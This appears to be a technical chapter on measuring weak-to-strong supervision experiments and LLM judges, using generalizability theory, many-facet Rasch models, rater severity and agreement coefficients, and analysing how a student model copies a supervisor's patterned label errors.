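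Suppose the experiment in the invented table had used only one supervisor. The variance between the students' scores would have been 52 with Supervisor 1, 91 with Supervisor 2 and 84 with Supervisor 3. These average 75.7, which is the student component of 71.7 plus the 4 for interaction and error. With only one column of scores, the experimenters could not separate the two. They also could not detect the supervisor component of 23.7, because a supervisor who lowers every score by 5 points leaves the differences between students unchanged.

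With only one student, the variance between supervisors would have been 16, 28 or 39, depending on the student. The average of these is 27.7, which equals the supervisor component plus the same 4. The experimenters could not have told whether a supervisor gives good labels or just suits that student.

The table has one run per combination, so the variance of 4 could come from interaction, chance or both. Training each student three times on each supervisor's labels would reduce it to 1.3 if it is all chance, but wouldn't help if it is all interaction. In that case, only adding more supervisors would help.

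The table also leaves out test questions as a facet. At 73 per cent accuracy, sampling error on 500 questions has a variance of about 3.9 in squared percentage points. If each of the nine models had its own 500 questions, that alone could explain the residual of 4. If all nine answered the same questions, much of this error would cancel, but a student that happened to suit those questions would do well with every supervisor, and the student component would include that luck. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends repeated trials for a similar reason. With one answer per question, nobody can tell whether a model has a particular strength on that question or made a lucky guess.

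Each repetition must also be a new run. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to score each answer three times, but the relay service returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8 per cent of the repeats. The variance between runs appeared to be zero until Anand noticed the identical response identifiers. Experimenters who retrain a student but keep its supervisor's labels unchanged have a milder version of this problem, because they miss the variation from retraining the supervisor.

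The example also has only one task, so the 71.7 includes any special aptitude for that task. The coefficient of 0.95 does not show whether the same student would come first on another task.

### Choices of object in recent AI studies

Several recent studies of AI evaluation use variance components, but they differ in what they treat as the object of measurement, so their results answer different questions.

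Anand's study is the closest to an oversight experiment with students as the object. Anand compared 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each, using nine language models as judges and about 350,000 judgements. The judge is a facet, as the supervisor would be. The interaction between system and judge has no number of test items under it in the error formula. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient therefore cannot exceed

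$$\frac{\sigma^2(\text{system})}{\sigma^2(\text{system}) + \sigma^2(\text{system} \times \text{judge})}$$

On questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, this limit was 0.60 for all nine judges and 0.80 for the six current models among them. The other three included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, so the limit depended heavily on which judges were considered acceptable. The algebra is the same for supervisors, and a longer test can't make up for having only one supervisor. The size of the effect may be quite different, though, because a judge only scores finished answers while a supervisor's labels change the student.

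Anand also found that the limit depended on the scoring method. When judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first than when it appeared second.

Other studies treat differences between models as error. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the guide to a software package, takes the case being assessed as the object and the prompt, model and run as facets. This suits someone who wants each case to get the same score whichever model marks it, but it would count differences between students as noise if applied to a weak-to-strong experiment without changing the object. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), the objects are 300 essay writers, and 24 combinations of AI components marked their work. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring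 Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) also takes writers as the object. It treats human and AI raters as random samples of possible raters, but treats its two types of writing task as fixed and estimates separate variance components for each.

A generalizability formula can include variance components that the data analysis doesn't estimate separately. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking how consistently chatbots recommend brands, the formula treats prompts as the object of measurement and has separate error terms for models and repeated queries. But the reported components come from a simpler analysis with one random effect for each combination of model and prompt, which can't separate variation due to the prompt from variation due to the model.

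A generalizability study can analyse errors instead of scores. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school lessons. They calculated the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, then decomposed the variance of these errors. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the variance, and the models' errors had much in common. Oversight experimenters could decompose supervisors' label errors in the same way to find out whether different supervisors fail on the same questions.

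Even a careful study may leave the generalizability coefficient almost unknown if it measures few objects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work into steps. The coefficient for the overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that nobody should base deployment decisions on the overall score, but the interval also allows for quite good reliability.

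Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asks how much an average score could have differed if researchers had made other reasonable choices. The analysis treats test items and prompt wordings as random, and judge models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three judges made up 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and the interaction between items and judges made up another 16.7 per cent. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5 per cent. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than those that included these sources of variance.

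More data can make a confidence interval based on a single judge less reliable. Messing resampled matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, and had language models judge them. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompt wordings. A 95 per cent interval based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78 per cent of the time, because it had narrowed around the average for that judge and wording. A weak-to-strong result from one supervisor and a very large test has the same weakness if a paper presents it as a result about weak supervisors in general.

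Messing's percentages don't apply directly to rankings of students. A judge who is harsh to everyone changes the average score but not the ranking, and models of rater severity estimate that harshness separately. Messing's model also omits the interaction between the tested system and the judge, and that interaction sets Anand's limit.

### Decomposing the three scores instead of the ratio

A PGR computed from a small gap can be enormous. If the table held PGRs instead of accuracies, a few such values could dominate all the variance components, because mean squares are computed from squared deviations.

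The division in PGR can also create interactions that are not in the scores. Suppose two supervisors score 54 and 62 per cent. Student A scores 64 with the weaker supervisor and 68 with the better one, while Student B scores 74 and 78. The better supervisor adds 4 points in both cases, so the scores show no interaction. If the ceilings are 84 for A and 94 for B, A's PGR falls from 0.33 to 0.27 with the better supervisor, while B's stays at 0.50. A decomposition of PGR would suggest that the better supervisor suits B and not A.

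Each student normally has one ceiling score per task, so a chance error in that score shifts the student's PGR with every supervisor, and the decomposition counts the shift as a real difference between students. An error in a supervisor's score likewise shifts every student's PGR with that supervisor.

Experimenters can avoid this by modelling the supervisor, student and ceiling scores together and calculating PGR at the end. Multivariate generalizability theory does something similar for tests with several scores. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, apply it to 419 school texts that two raters marked on eight scales, such as spelling and organisation. They estimate variance components for each scale and covariances between scales, which show how far pupils who do well on one scale also do well on another. They can then correct the correlations between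 scales for measurement error.

In an oversight experiment, the three scores would take the place of the scales. The covariances would answer questions that PGR mixes together:

- Do supervisors with higher scores produce better students?
- Do the students with the highest ceilings also do best after weak supervision?
- Do hard tasks lower all three scores equally?

The standard formulas have to be adapted somewhat, because the supervisor's score does not depend on a student and the ceiling does not depend on a supervisor. No one appears to have published a generalizability analysis of weak-to-strong training.

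The choice of scale also matters, because accuracy cannot go above 100 per cent and a model that already scores 90 has less room to improve than one that scores 50. The Stanford chapter therefore models the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. On this scale, its effects for ability, difficulty and interaction add up. Raising the log-odds by 0.5 takes a model from 50 to 62 per cent, or from 90 to 94. On the percentage scale, the same improvement would look like an interaction, because the first model gains 12 points and the second gains 4.

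The log-odds scale does not always reduce the interaction. Converting the nine accuracies in the invented table to log-odds gives coefficients of 0.91 and 0.69 instead of 0.95 and 0.72, because the interaction and error become a larger share of the variance. Messing compared the two approaches on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Differences between questions were the largest component in both, but the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7 to 6.1 per cent on the log-odds scale. Both analyses are worth reporting if their conclusions differ.

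Fitting the log-odds model to individual right and wrong answers is better than converting percentages to log-odds, because a perfect score has infinite log-odds. Experimenters should then convert the fitted scores back to accuracy before they calculate PGR, since PGR depends on the scale.

### Estimating the variance components

The invented example used the method of mean squares, which sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves the equations. In the full design with one run per combination, the student component is

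$$\hat\sigma^2(o) = \frac{MS(o) - MS(ow) - MS(ot) + MS(owt)}{n_w n_t}$$

The method is simple and assumes no particular distribution, but these formulas require a complete table with the same number of runs in each cell. The estimates can also be very imprecise. Shavelson and Webb call this the theory's "Achilles heel" and note that the component for the object of measurement is usually less stable than the components for error. Their formula gives a standard error of about 73 for the student component of 71.7 in the invented table, and 2.8 for the residual of 4.

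Because the method subtracts mean squares, it can give a negative estimate for a component, even though a variance can't be negative. Teaching notes from Iowa State University give an example from a barley experiment with two containers of three plants for each treatment. If the variance between plants is 2.0, the container averages should differ somewhat even when the containers have no effect. If the averages have a variance of only 0.20, the estimated variance between containers is −0.27. The same could happen with supervisors if their students' average scores were very similar by chance. *Negative Variance Component Estimates*, a page from the statistics software company SAS, also lists outliers as a possible cause, and Shavelson and Webb add that the model itself may be wrong.

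Cronbach and colleagues recommended replacing a negative estimate with zero, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does this. The replacement biases the estimates upwards because it removes errors in only one direction. Studies that report a zero should therefore disclose whether the original estimate was negative.

Likelihood methods estimate variance components by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variances in small samples. For three independent scores with an unknown mean, it divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, which makes the estimate a third too low on average. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this, as Harville explains in *Maximum Likelihood Approaches to Variance Component Estimation and to Related Problems*. Thompson (1962) had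 already used a restricted likelihood to rule out negative values in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*.

For the invented table, REML gives the same variance components as mean squares because the table is complete and all the estimates are positive. Its main advantage is that it can handle missing cells, which are common in weak-to-strong experiments because experimenters have no reason to train a student on labels from a more capable supervisor. Messing used REML for the same kind of crossed model, with the R package lme4.

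REML software usually sets a negative variance estimate to zero. The Iowa State notes warn that a zero drops the component from the model, so the barley analysis would treat plants in the same container as independent. Similarly, with a zero supervisor component, the software would treat students trained by the same supervisor as independent evidence about weak supervision, even though three supervisors are far too few to show that supervisors don't differ.

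Bayesian models avoid negative values by giving each component a prior distribution that puts no weight below zero. The data then narrow this distribution, which gives a range of plausible values for each component instead of a single number. A supervisor component that might be anything from 0 to 60 therefore stays in the analysis with that uncertainty. The same calculation gives a range for both coefficients and, if the model includes all three scores, for PGR. Shavelson and Webb considered this an attractive solution in 1981, when few researchers had tried it.

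However, the prior matters most when there are few conditions to learn from. With three supervisors, two reasonable priors could give quite different estimates of the supervisor variance component, so analysts should repeat the calculation with more than one prior and report how much the coefficients change.

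## Models of rater severity and agreement

Variance components show how much supervisors differ as a group, but not which one is too harsh or how to correct its labels. Examination boards have the same problem with essay markers, and psychometricians developed rater models to deal with it. When these models are applied to weak supervision, each weak supervisor is a rater, the proposed answers are the work being rated and the labels are the ratings.

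*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two common rater effects. Severity is a rater's tendency to score the same work lower than other raters do. Centrality is a preference for the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad work look more alike. A supervisor that only answers yes or no can't show centrality because its scale has no middle, but it can show severity by marking too many answers as incorrect.

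### Coefficients of agreement

Researchers usually check labels by measuring how often raters agree. Suppose two supervisors label the same 100 proposed answers.

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: incorrect | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, but even random labels would sometimes match. If A marked 60 per cent of answers correct at random and B marked 50 per cent, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or half of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

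$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.6$$

For scores on a scale, a weighted kappa treats a near miss as partial agreement.

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. If the two supervisors each mark 95 of the 100 answers correct and agree on 92, chance agreement is 90.5 per cent and kappa is only 0.16. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data on summaries, pairs of raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5 per cent of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.50. They attribute the low kappas in their data to raters using the scale very unevenly, with many scores of 7 out of 7.

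Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance across a pool of raters, even if some labels are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and researchers can choose how heavily to weight larger differences between scores.

The intraclass correlation gives the share of variance in numerical scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. One version measures consistency, and another measures absolute agreement. Two raters are perfectly consistent but not in absolute agreement if one always scores 10 points below the other. When every rater scores every piece, the two versions match the generalizability and dependability coefficients, respectively, for a single rater.

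None of these coefficients measures whether the labels are right. In the table, the supervisors' average accuracy is 90 per cent if all 80 shared labels are right and 60 per cent if 30 of them are wrong, but kappa is 0.6 in both cases. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters can agree on a biased assessment. It adds that raters with very different severities should disagree on some items, and that applying their own standards consistently matters more than agreeing with each other.

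### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's standard and separates it from the quality of the work:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* gives work *n* a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1 on dimension *i*. The quality of the work is $\theta_n$ and the rater's severity is $\rho_j$. The dimension also has a severity, $\delta_i$, because high scores may be harder to get for factual accuracy than for fluency. The category threshold $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*.

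Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a severity of 0.5 and the threshold is 0. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 1, so the odds in favour of the higher score are about 2.7 to 1. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the odds are even.

When two raters score the same summary on the same dimension, the other terms in the model cancel, so the difference between their log-odds is the difference between their severities, however good or bad the summary is. The model can therefore estimate how much harsher one rater is than another without an answer key, and then adjust the scores for that difference.

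The model infers quality from the ratings alone, so any error that all the raters share becomes part of the quality estimate. If every supervisor is too generous to confident answers, the model will overestimate the quality of those answers. The model also estimates each supervisor's severity relative to the others, so only work of known quality can show whether the supervisors as a group are too harsh.

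### Linking raters and checking the fit

Raters need some work in common before the model can compare them. Suppose one supervisor labels only chess answers and another labels only answers about ethics. If the chess answers get low marks, either the answers are poor or the supervisor is harsh. Adding 1 to the chess supervisor's severity and 1 to the quality of every chess answer leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a guide to the rating software Facets, the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions in such cases.

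Raters can be linked through a chain of shared items, for example if A shares some with B and B shares others with C. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item, but note that repeated ratings don't help if separate groups of raters never score the same work. If most work can have only one rating, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend giving all raters the same linking set. This is easy in weak-to-strong experiments, because the supervisors are programs that can all label the same few hundred questions.

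Fit statistics compare each rating with the model's prediction. The analyst divides the difference by the model's predicted standard deviation and squares the result. Outfit is the average of these squares over a rater's scores. Infit is a weighted average in which a single outlying score counts for less. Both should be close to 1. A value of 1.5 means that the scores vary 50 per cent more than predicted, perhaps because the rater is careless, and a value well below 1 means that they vary less than predicted. A harsh rater can have a perfect fit, since the model already accounts for severity. Jin and Eckes (2022) also found infit unsuitable for detecting raters who prefer the middle of the scale.

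The Rasch model assumes that every rater responds equally sharply to differences in quality. The graded response model instead includes a discrimination parameter, $\alpha$, which can differ between raters:

$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta_k)}}$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the probability of a score of $k$ or more is 0.5. For work 1 unit above that point, a rater with a discrimination of 2 gives at least $k$ with probability 0.88, and a rater with a discrimination of 0.5 with probability 0.62. For work 1 unit below it, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.38. The second rater's scores contain less information about quality, even though the rater is no harsher. Correcting for severity wouldn't help, so the model gives those scores less weight.

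Estimating the extra parameters takes more data, and studies of AI raters often include only ten or twenty models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing, for which statisticians developed these methods.

### How harsh AI raters are

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) registered hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public essay-scoring dataset. Each model scored every essay three times.

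On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change this correlation, so someone who chose a judge by correlation would not notice the 219-point gap between the two models' averages.

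On the English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while the eleven models' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent. Eleven raters would normally span a wider range than two, but the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the humans'.

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. Sunkavalli first predicted that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with the human scores. The largest reversal between two models was 0.029 in weighted kappa, well within the 0.107 that chance could produce. Sunkavalli also predicted that a new model version could change severity without changing agreement. All five version changes in the study shifted severity, by as much as 133 points, but agreement usually shifted too. Experimenters therefore need to record the exact version of a supervisor, since an update can change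 both its severity and its agreement with human scores.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, studied nine language models on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. In the original project, 11,143 people rated social media comments by answering ten questions, which ranged from sentiment to calls for genocide. To put the models on the human scale, Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated the models' severities.

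A severe rater in this study is one that is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human. GPT-OSS 120B's severity was 0.58 below GPT-5.4's, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about 1.8 times as high. However, asking the questions in reverse order raised GPT-OSS 120B's severity by about 0.6, so severity depends partly on the prompt.

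The models are also a real example of raters who agree with one another but share a bias. Their alpha on whether a comment was hate speech was 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the human raters. But they matched the median human answer less well on this question than on any other, and all nine labeled comments as hate speech more readily than their general severity predicted. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training makes models apply the label to any negative language near a mention of an identity group.

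Raters can also agree closely when the scale works badly. The models' alpha was 0.76 on whether a comment calls for violence, but the category thresholds were out of order. This happens when, for example, the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is easier than the step before it. At least one answer is then never the most likely for any comment, so the scale has fewer than five useful points. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring answers.

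### Errors that severity does not explain

Describing a rater's severity with a single value assumes that the rater is equally harsh on all work. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly from this assumption. Sunkavalli found two patterns that subtracting a constant can't correct. On two of the four sets of English essays, every model was harsher on stronger essays than on weaker ones, while on another set most models showed the opposite pattern.

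In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same work is hard for people and language models to judge. They fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 small open-weight language models gave to 1,600 news summaries. They calculated "residual hardness", the average absolute difference between the actual and predicted ratings of a summary on one dimension.

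The two groups' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the rank correlation for residual hardness was only 0.09. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven larger models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69 and the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. Judging whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the models in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for people. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for people.

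Residual hardness estimated from only a few raters is noisy, which would lower the correlation even if both groups struggled with the same summaries. But noise doesn't easily explain why the models had more trouble on one dimension and people on another. The small supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment may therefore make errors on different questions than a person would, even if the two are about equally accurate.

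*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the graded response model to check whether AI judges score consistently when the prompt changes slightly. Seven AI models scored summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images using four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. Each version had its own discrimination and thresholds, but all four shared the same quality estimates.

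A judge passed if it met two conditions. The spread of estimated quality among items with the same score had to vary by no more than 10 per cent between prompts, and at least 70 per cent of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect differences between items rather than estimation error. No model passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of the four criteria for summaries but failed on coherence, because small changes in the prompt affected its scores too much.

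Some failures came from the rating scale. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for the naturalness of conversations with a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

Reliability on the image tasks was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the models' scores had almost no correlation with human scores. Reliability here measures only how consistent a judge is with itself, so it can be high even if the judge is scoring something other than what people mean by quality.

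### Correcting human ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to human ratings from an OpenAI project on training models to summarise text. Fifteen raters scored summaries of news articles on four dimensions. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

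The correction changed the ranking. By average rating, the best model was T5, which had learned from example summaries. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because their raters were lenient.

Severity may not explain such a large change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater among them would lower all 19 scores, leaving the ranking mostly unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each source because they could not estimate a joint model that included the source as a facet. Estimates from separate models are comparable only if they share a zero point, so fitting the models separately may have caused some of the change in ranking. Casabianca and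 Beiting-Parrish present the study as a proof of concept.

### Adjusting scores and budgeting error

Linacre (1993), in *Generalizability Theory and Rasch Measurement*, notes that generalizability theory produces a table of variances, while a Rasch analysis produces a map with the work, the raters and the dimensions on one scale. The map is useful for correcting a particular supervisor's scores, and the table for predicting how much error would remain with a different number of supervisors.

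Generalizability theory and Facets also need different data. According to Linacre's help page for Facets, generalizability theory can be used when each rater works at only one test centre, whereas Facets needs some overlap, for example if raters at every centre score the same videotaped performances. Facets can also handle missing ratings, planned or unplanned.

Sunkavalli's variance components show how the two methods work together. If a randomly chosen model scores an ENEM essay once, the score has a standard error of 98 points around the average that all such models would give. Removing differences in severity would reduce the standard error to 75 points. The remaining error comes almost entirely from models disagreeing about particular essays and from chance differences between repeated scores. The experimenters would have to average over more models to reduce it.

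Correction did less to bring the models closer to the human scores. Subtracting each model's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600 and human scores as the standard, Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays before correction. Correction reduced this to 10 per cent but raised the share wrongly passed from 1 to 16 per cent.

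*Reducing attenuation bias in regression analyses involving rating scale data* (Glas, Jorgensen and ten Hove, 2024) combines item response theory and generalizability theory in one model. In one of its examples, four raters watched six recordings of each of 34 teachers and answered 35 questions about each recording. An item response model converts the answers into one score for each combination of teacher, rater and recording. A generalizability model then splits the variance of these scores into components. Glas and colleagues estimate both parts together, so uncertainty about the scores carries over into the variance components. An oversight experiment could analyse labels in the same way, with supervisors as the raters and tasks in place of the recordings.

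### When a student has already learned from the labels

Researchers can correct a judge's severity at any time if its scores are the end product, but they have to do so before training if the scores are training labels.

Suppose a supervisor has a severity of 1, so it gives a probability of 0.50 to an answer that an unbiased supervisor would give 0.73. Before training, the experimenters can add 1 to the log-odds of every label, which raises the 0.50 to 0.73. Correcting the labels is harder if the supervisor only answers yes or no, because its severity shows that it says no too often, but not which of those answers are wrong.

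Correcting the labels after training doesn't change the student, but it can distort the PGR, because a higher supervisor score lowers the ratio. The new ratio compares the student with labels it wasn't trained on, so the supervisor's score should come from the same version of the supervisor that labelled the training data.

Experimenters can sometimes correct the student's answers instead. If the student has become equally strict on every question, experimenters can lower the cut-off probability above which it answers yes. But they need some correct labels, or the share of answers that are correct, to choose the new cut-off. A single cut-off also won't help if the student has become strict on some questions and lenient on others.

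Dividing the labelling between supervisors can produce that problem. If a harsh supervisor labels all the chemistry questions and a lenient one labels all the history questions, the student may learn that proposed answers in chemistry are usually wrong. If both supervisors also label a shared linking set, the experimenters can estimate the difference in severity and correct the labels before training. They also have to record which supervisor produced each label.

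Paired comparisons, which are common in reward modelling, remove severity without a correction. If a supervisor judges answers A and B with the same severity $\rho$, the log-odds that it prefers A are

$$(\theta_A - \rho) - (\theta_B - \rho) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

This may partly explain why Anand found much less interaction between systems and judges when the judges compared answers instead of scoring them. But a supervisor that prefers longer answers will still favour them in a comparison, and the student can learn that preference.

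## Which supervisor errors the student copies

A perfectly consistent supervisor can produce a worse student than an erratic one. Suppose two supervisors each label 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. One mislabels a different random fifth of the questions each time it labels the set. Two of its labellings agree on 68 per cent of the questions on average, because both are right on 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). The other supervisor always mislabels the longest fifth of the questions, so its labellings agree on 100 per cent.

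Any coefficient of agreement would be higher for the length-biased supervisor than for the random one. But random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, so the random supervisor's student may answer nearly all of them correctly. The length-biased supervisor's student can learn to answer long questions wrongly. If it learns this perfectly, it will score 80 per cent and have a PGR of zero.

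Whether the student can predict the supervisor's errors matters more than whether the supervisor repeats them. If a supervisor made random errors once and then gave the same labels every time, it would be as consistent as the length-biased supervisor, but the student would learn nothing from its errors that applied to new questions.

| Supervisor (each 80 per cent accurate) | Agreement between two labellings | What the errors can teach the student |
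|---|---|---|
| Random errors, new each time | 68% | Nothing |
| Random errors, the same each time | 100% | Nothing that applies to new questions |
| Wrong on the longest fifth | 100% | To answer long questions wrongly |

### When random errors cancel out

Random errors cancel out only if the student has enough labels for each kind of question. Suppose the student groups similar questions that share a right answer and goes by the majority label in each group. It would be right 80 per cent of the time with one label per group, 90 per cent with three and 98 per cent with nine.

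The noise also has to be symmetric, which means that the supervisor wrongly flips yes and no labels equally often. If it flips a fraction ε of each, and *p* is the probability that the right answer is yes given what the student can tell about the question, the label says yes with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Suppose the supervisor flips each label with probability ε = 0.2. A question whose right answer is yes with probability *p* = 0.7 then gets a yes label 62 per cent of the time, and one with *p* = 0.5 still gets a yes label half the time. The student becomes less confident, but its answers don't change. Now suppose the supervisor instead flips 40 per cent of the yes labels and none of the no labels. If half the right answers are yes, it is still 80 per cent accurate. But a question with *p* = 0.7 now gets a yes label only 42 per cent of the time, so the student answers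 no, and more data would make it more likely to do so.

Patterned errors do harm only if the student can represent the pattern and trains for long enough to learn it. If a student couldn't tell long questions from short ones, the length-biased supervisor's errors would act as random noise in its training. The damage also depends on the mix of questions in the test. A student that gets every long question wrong and every short one right scores 80 per cent when a fifth of the questions are long, but 50 per cent when half of them are. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite evidence that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training when the data shift in this way.

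Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) generalize the averaging argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They show that a student is more likely to beat its supervisor if it approximates the supervisor's posterior mean, roughly the average of the predictions the supervisor could have made after its training. Such a student avoids the supervisor's random deviations from that average but copies any error in the average itself. With squared-error loss, making the student larger can be enough to bring it close to the average.

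### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how different error patterns affect the student. In the simplest test, they trained simple classifiers on a fixed numerical representation of the SciQ questions, taken from a medium-sized language model. The supervisors used only the first few features of the representation, while the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly. It did little better than its supervisors. They then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to give the same accuracy. The student trained on these labels scored well above their accuracy.

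Another test mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's score came close to the supervisor's score before the flips. The student had filtered out the added noise but copied the supervisor's own mistakes.

In a larger test, they made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same accuracy. One set came from a real weak model. For the others, they started with correct labels and flipped one of the following:

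- random questions
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model got right most confidently

PGR varied widely between the sets, even though the supervisors were equally accurate. Burns and colleagues note that it is easy to choose errors that lead to good results, such as random noise, but that we learn little from them about supervision by humans, whose errors have their own structure.

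With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's labels, it often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. This happened much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts. In the main experiments on language tasks, stopping training at the best point instead of at the end raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues found that adding random noise to a weak model's labels made students imitate their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but didn't improve the final result.

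In an extreme version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's opinion of the answer to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, and its PGRs had a spread of 0.108 around the average. These results matter if future models find human errors easy to imitate. The student's underlying ability had not changed, so a low PGR can mean that the labels were easy to imitate, not that the student lacked the knowledge.

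### Agreement when the supervisor is right or wrong

The share of questions on which student and supervisor agree is hard to interpret by itself, because a good student should agree with its supervisor whenever the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong.

On a yes-or-no task, these two rates determine the student's score. If the supervisor's accuracy is W, and the student agrees with it on a share $a_r$ of its right answers and $a_w$ of its wrong ones, the student's accuracy is

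$$S = W a_r + (1-W)(1-a_w)$$

Suppose W is 0.70, $a_r$ is 0.90 and $a_w$ is 0.60. The student keeps 63 of the supervisor's 70 points of accuracy and corrects 12 of its 30 points of error, so it scores 75 per cent and agrees with the supervisor on 81 per cent of items. A second student with an $a_r$ of 0.95 and an $a_w$ of 0.72 would also score about 75 per cent. It would lose fewer of the supervisor's right answers but copy more of the wrong ones, and PGR would not distinguish between the two students.

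Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on the supervisors' mistakes. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels. The confidence loss also reduced agreement, mainly on the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers were correct more often than they matched the supervisor's.

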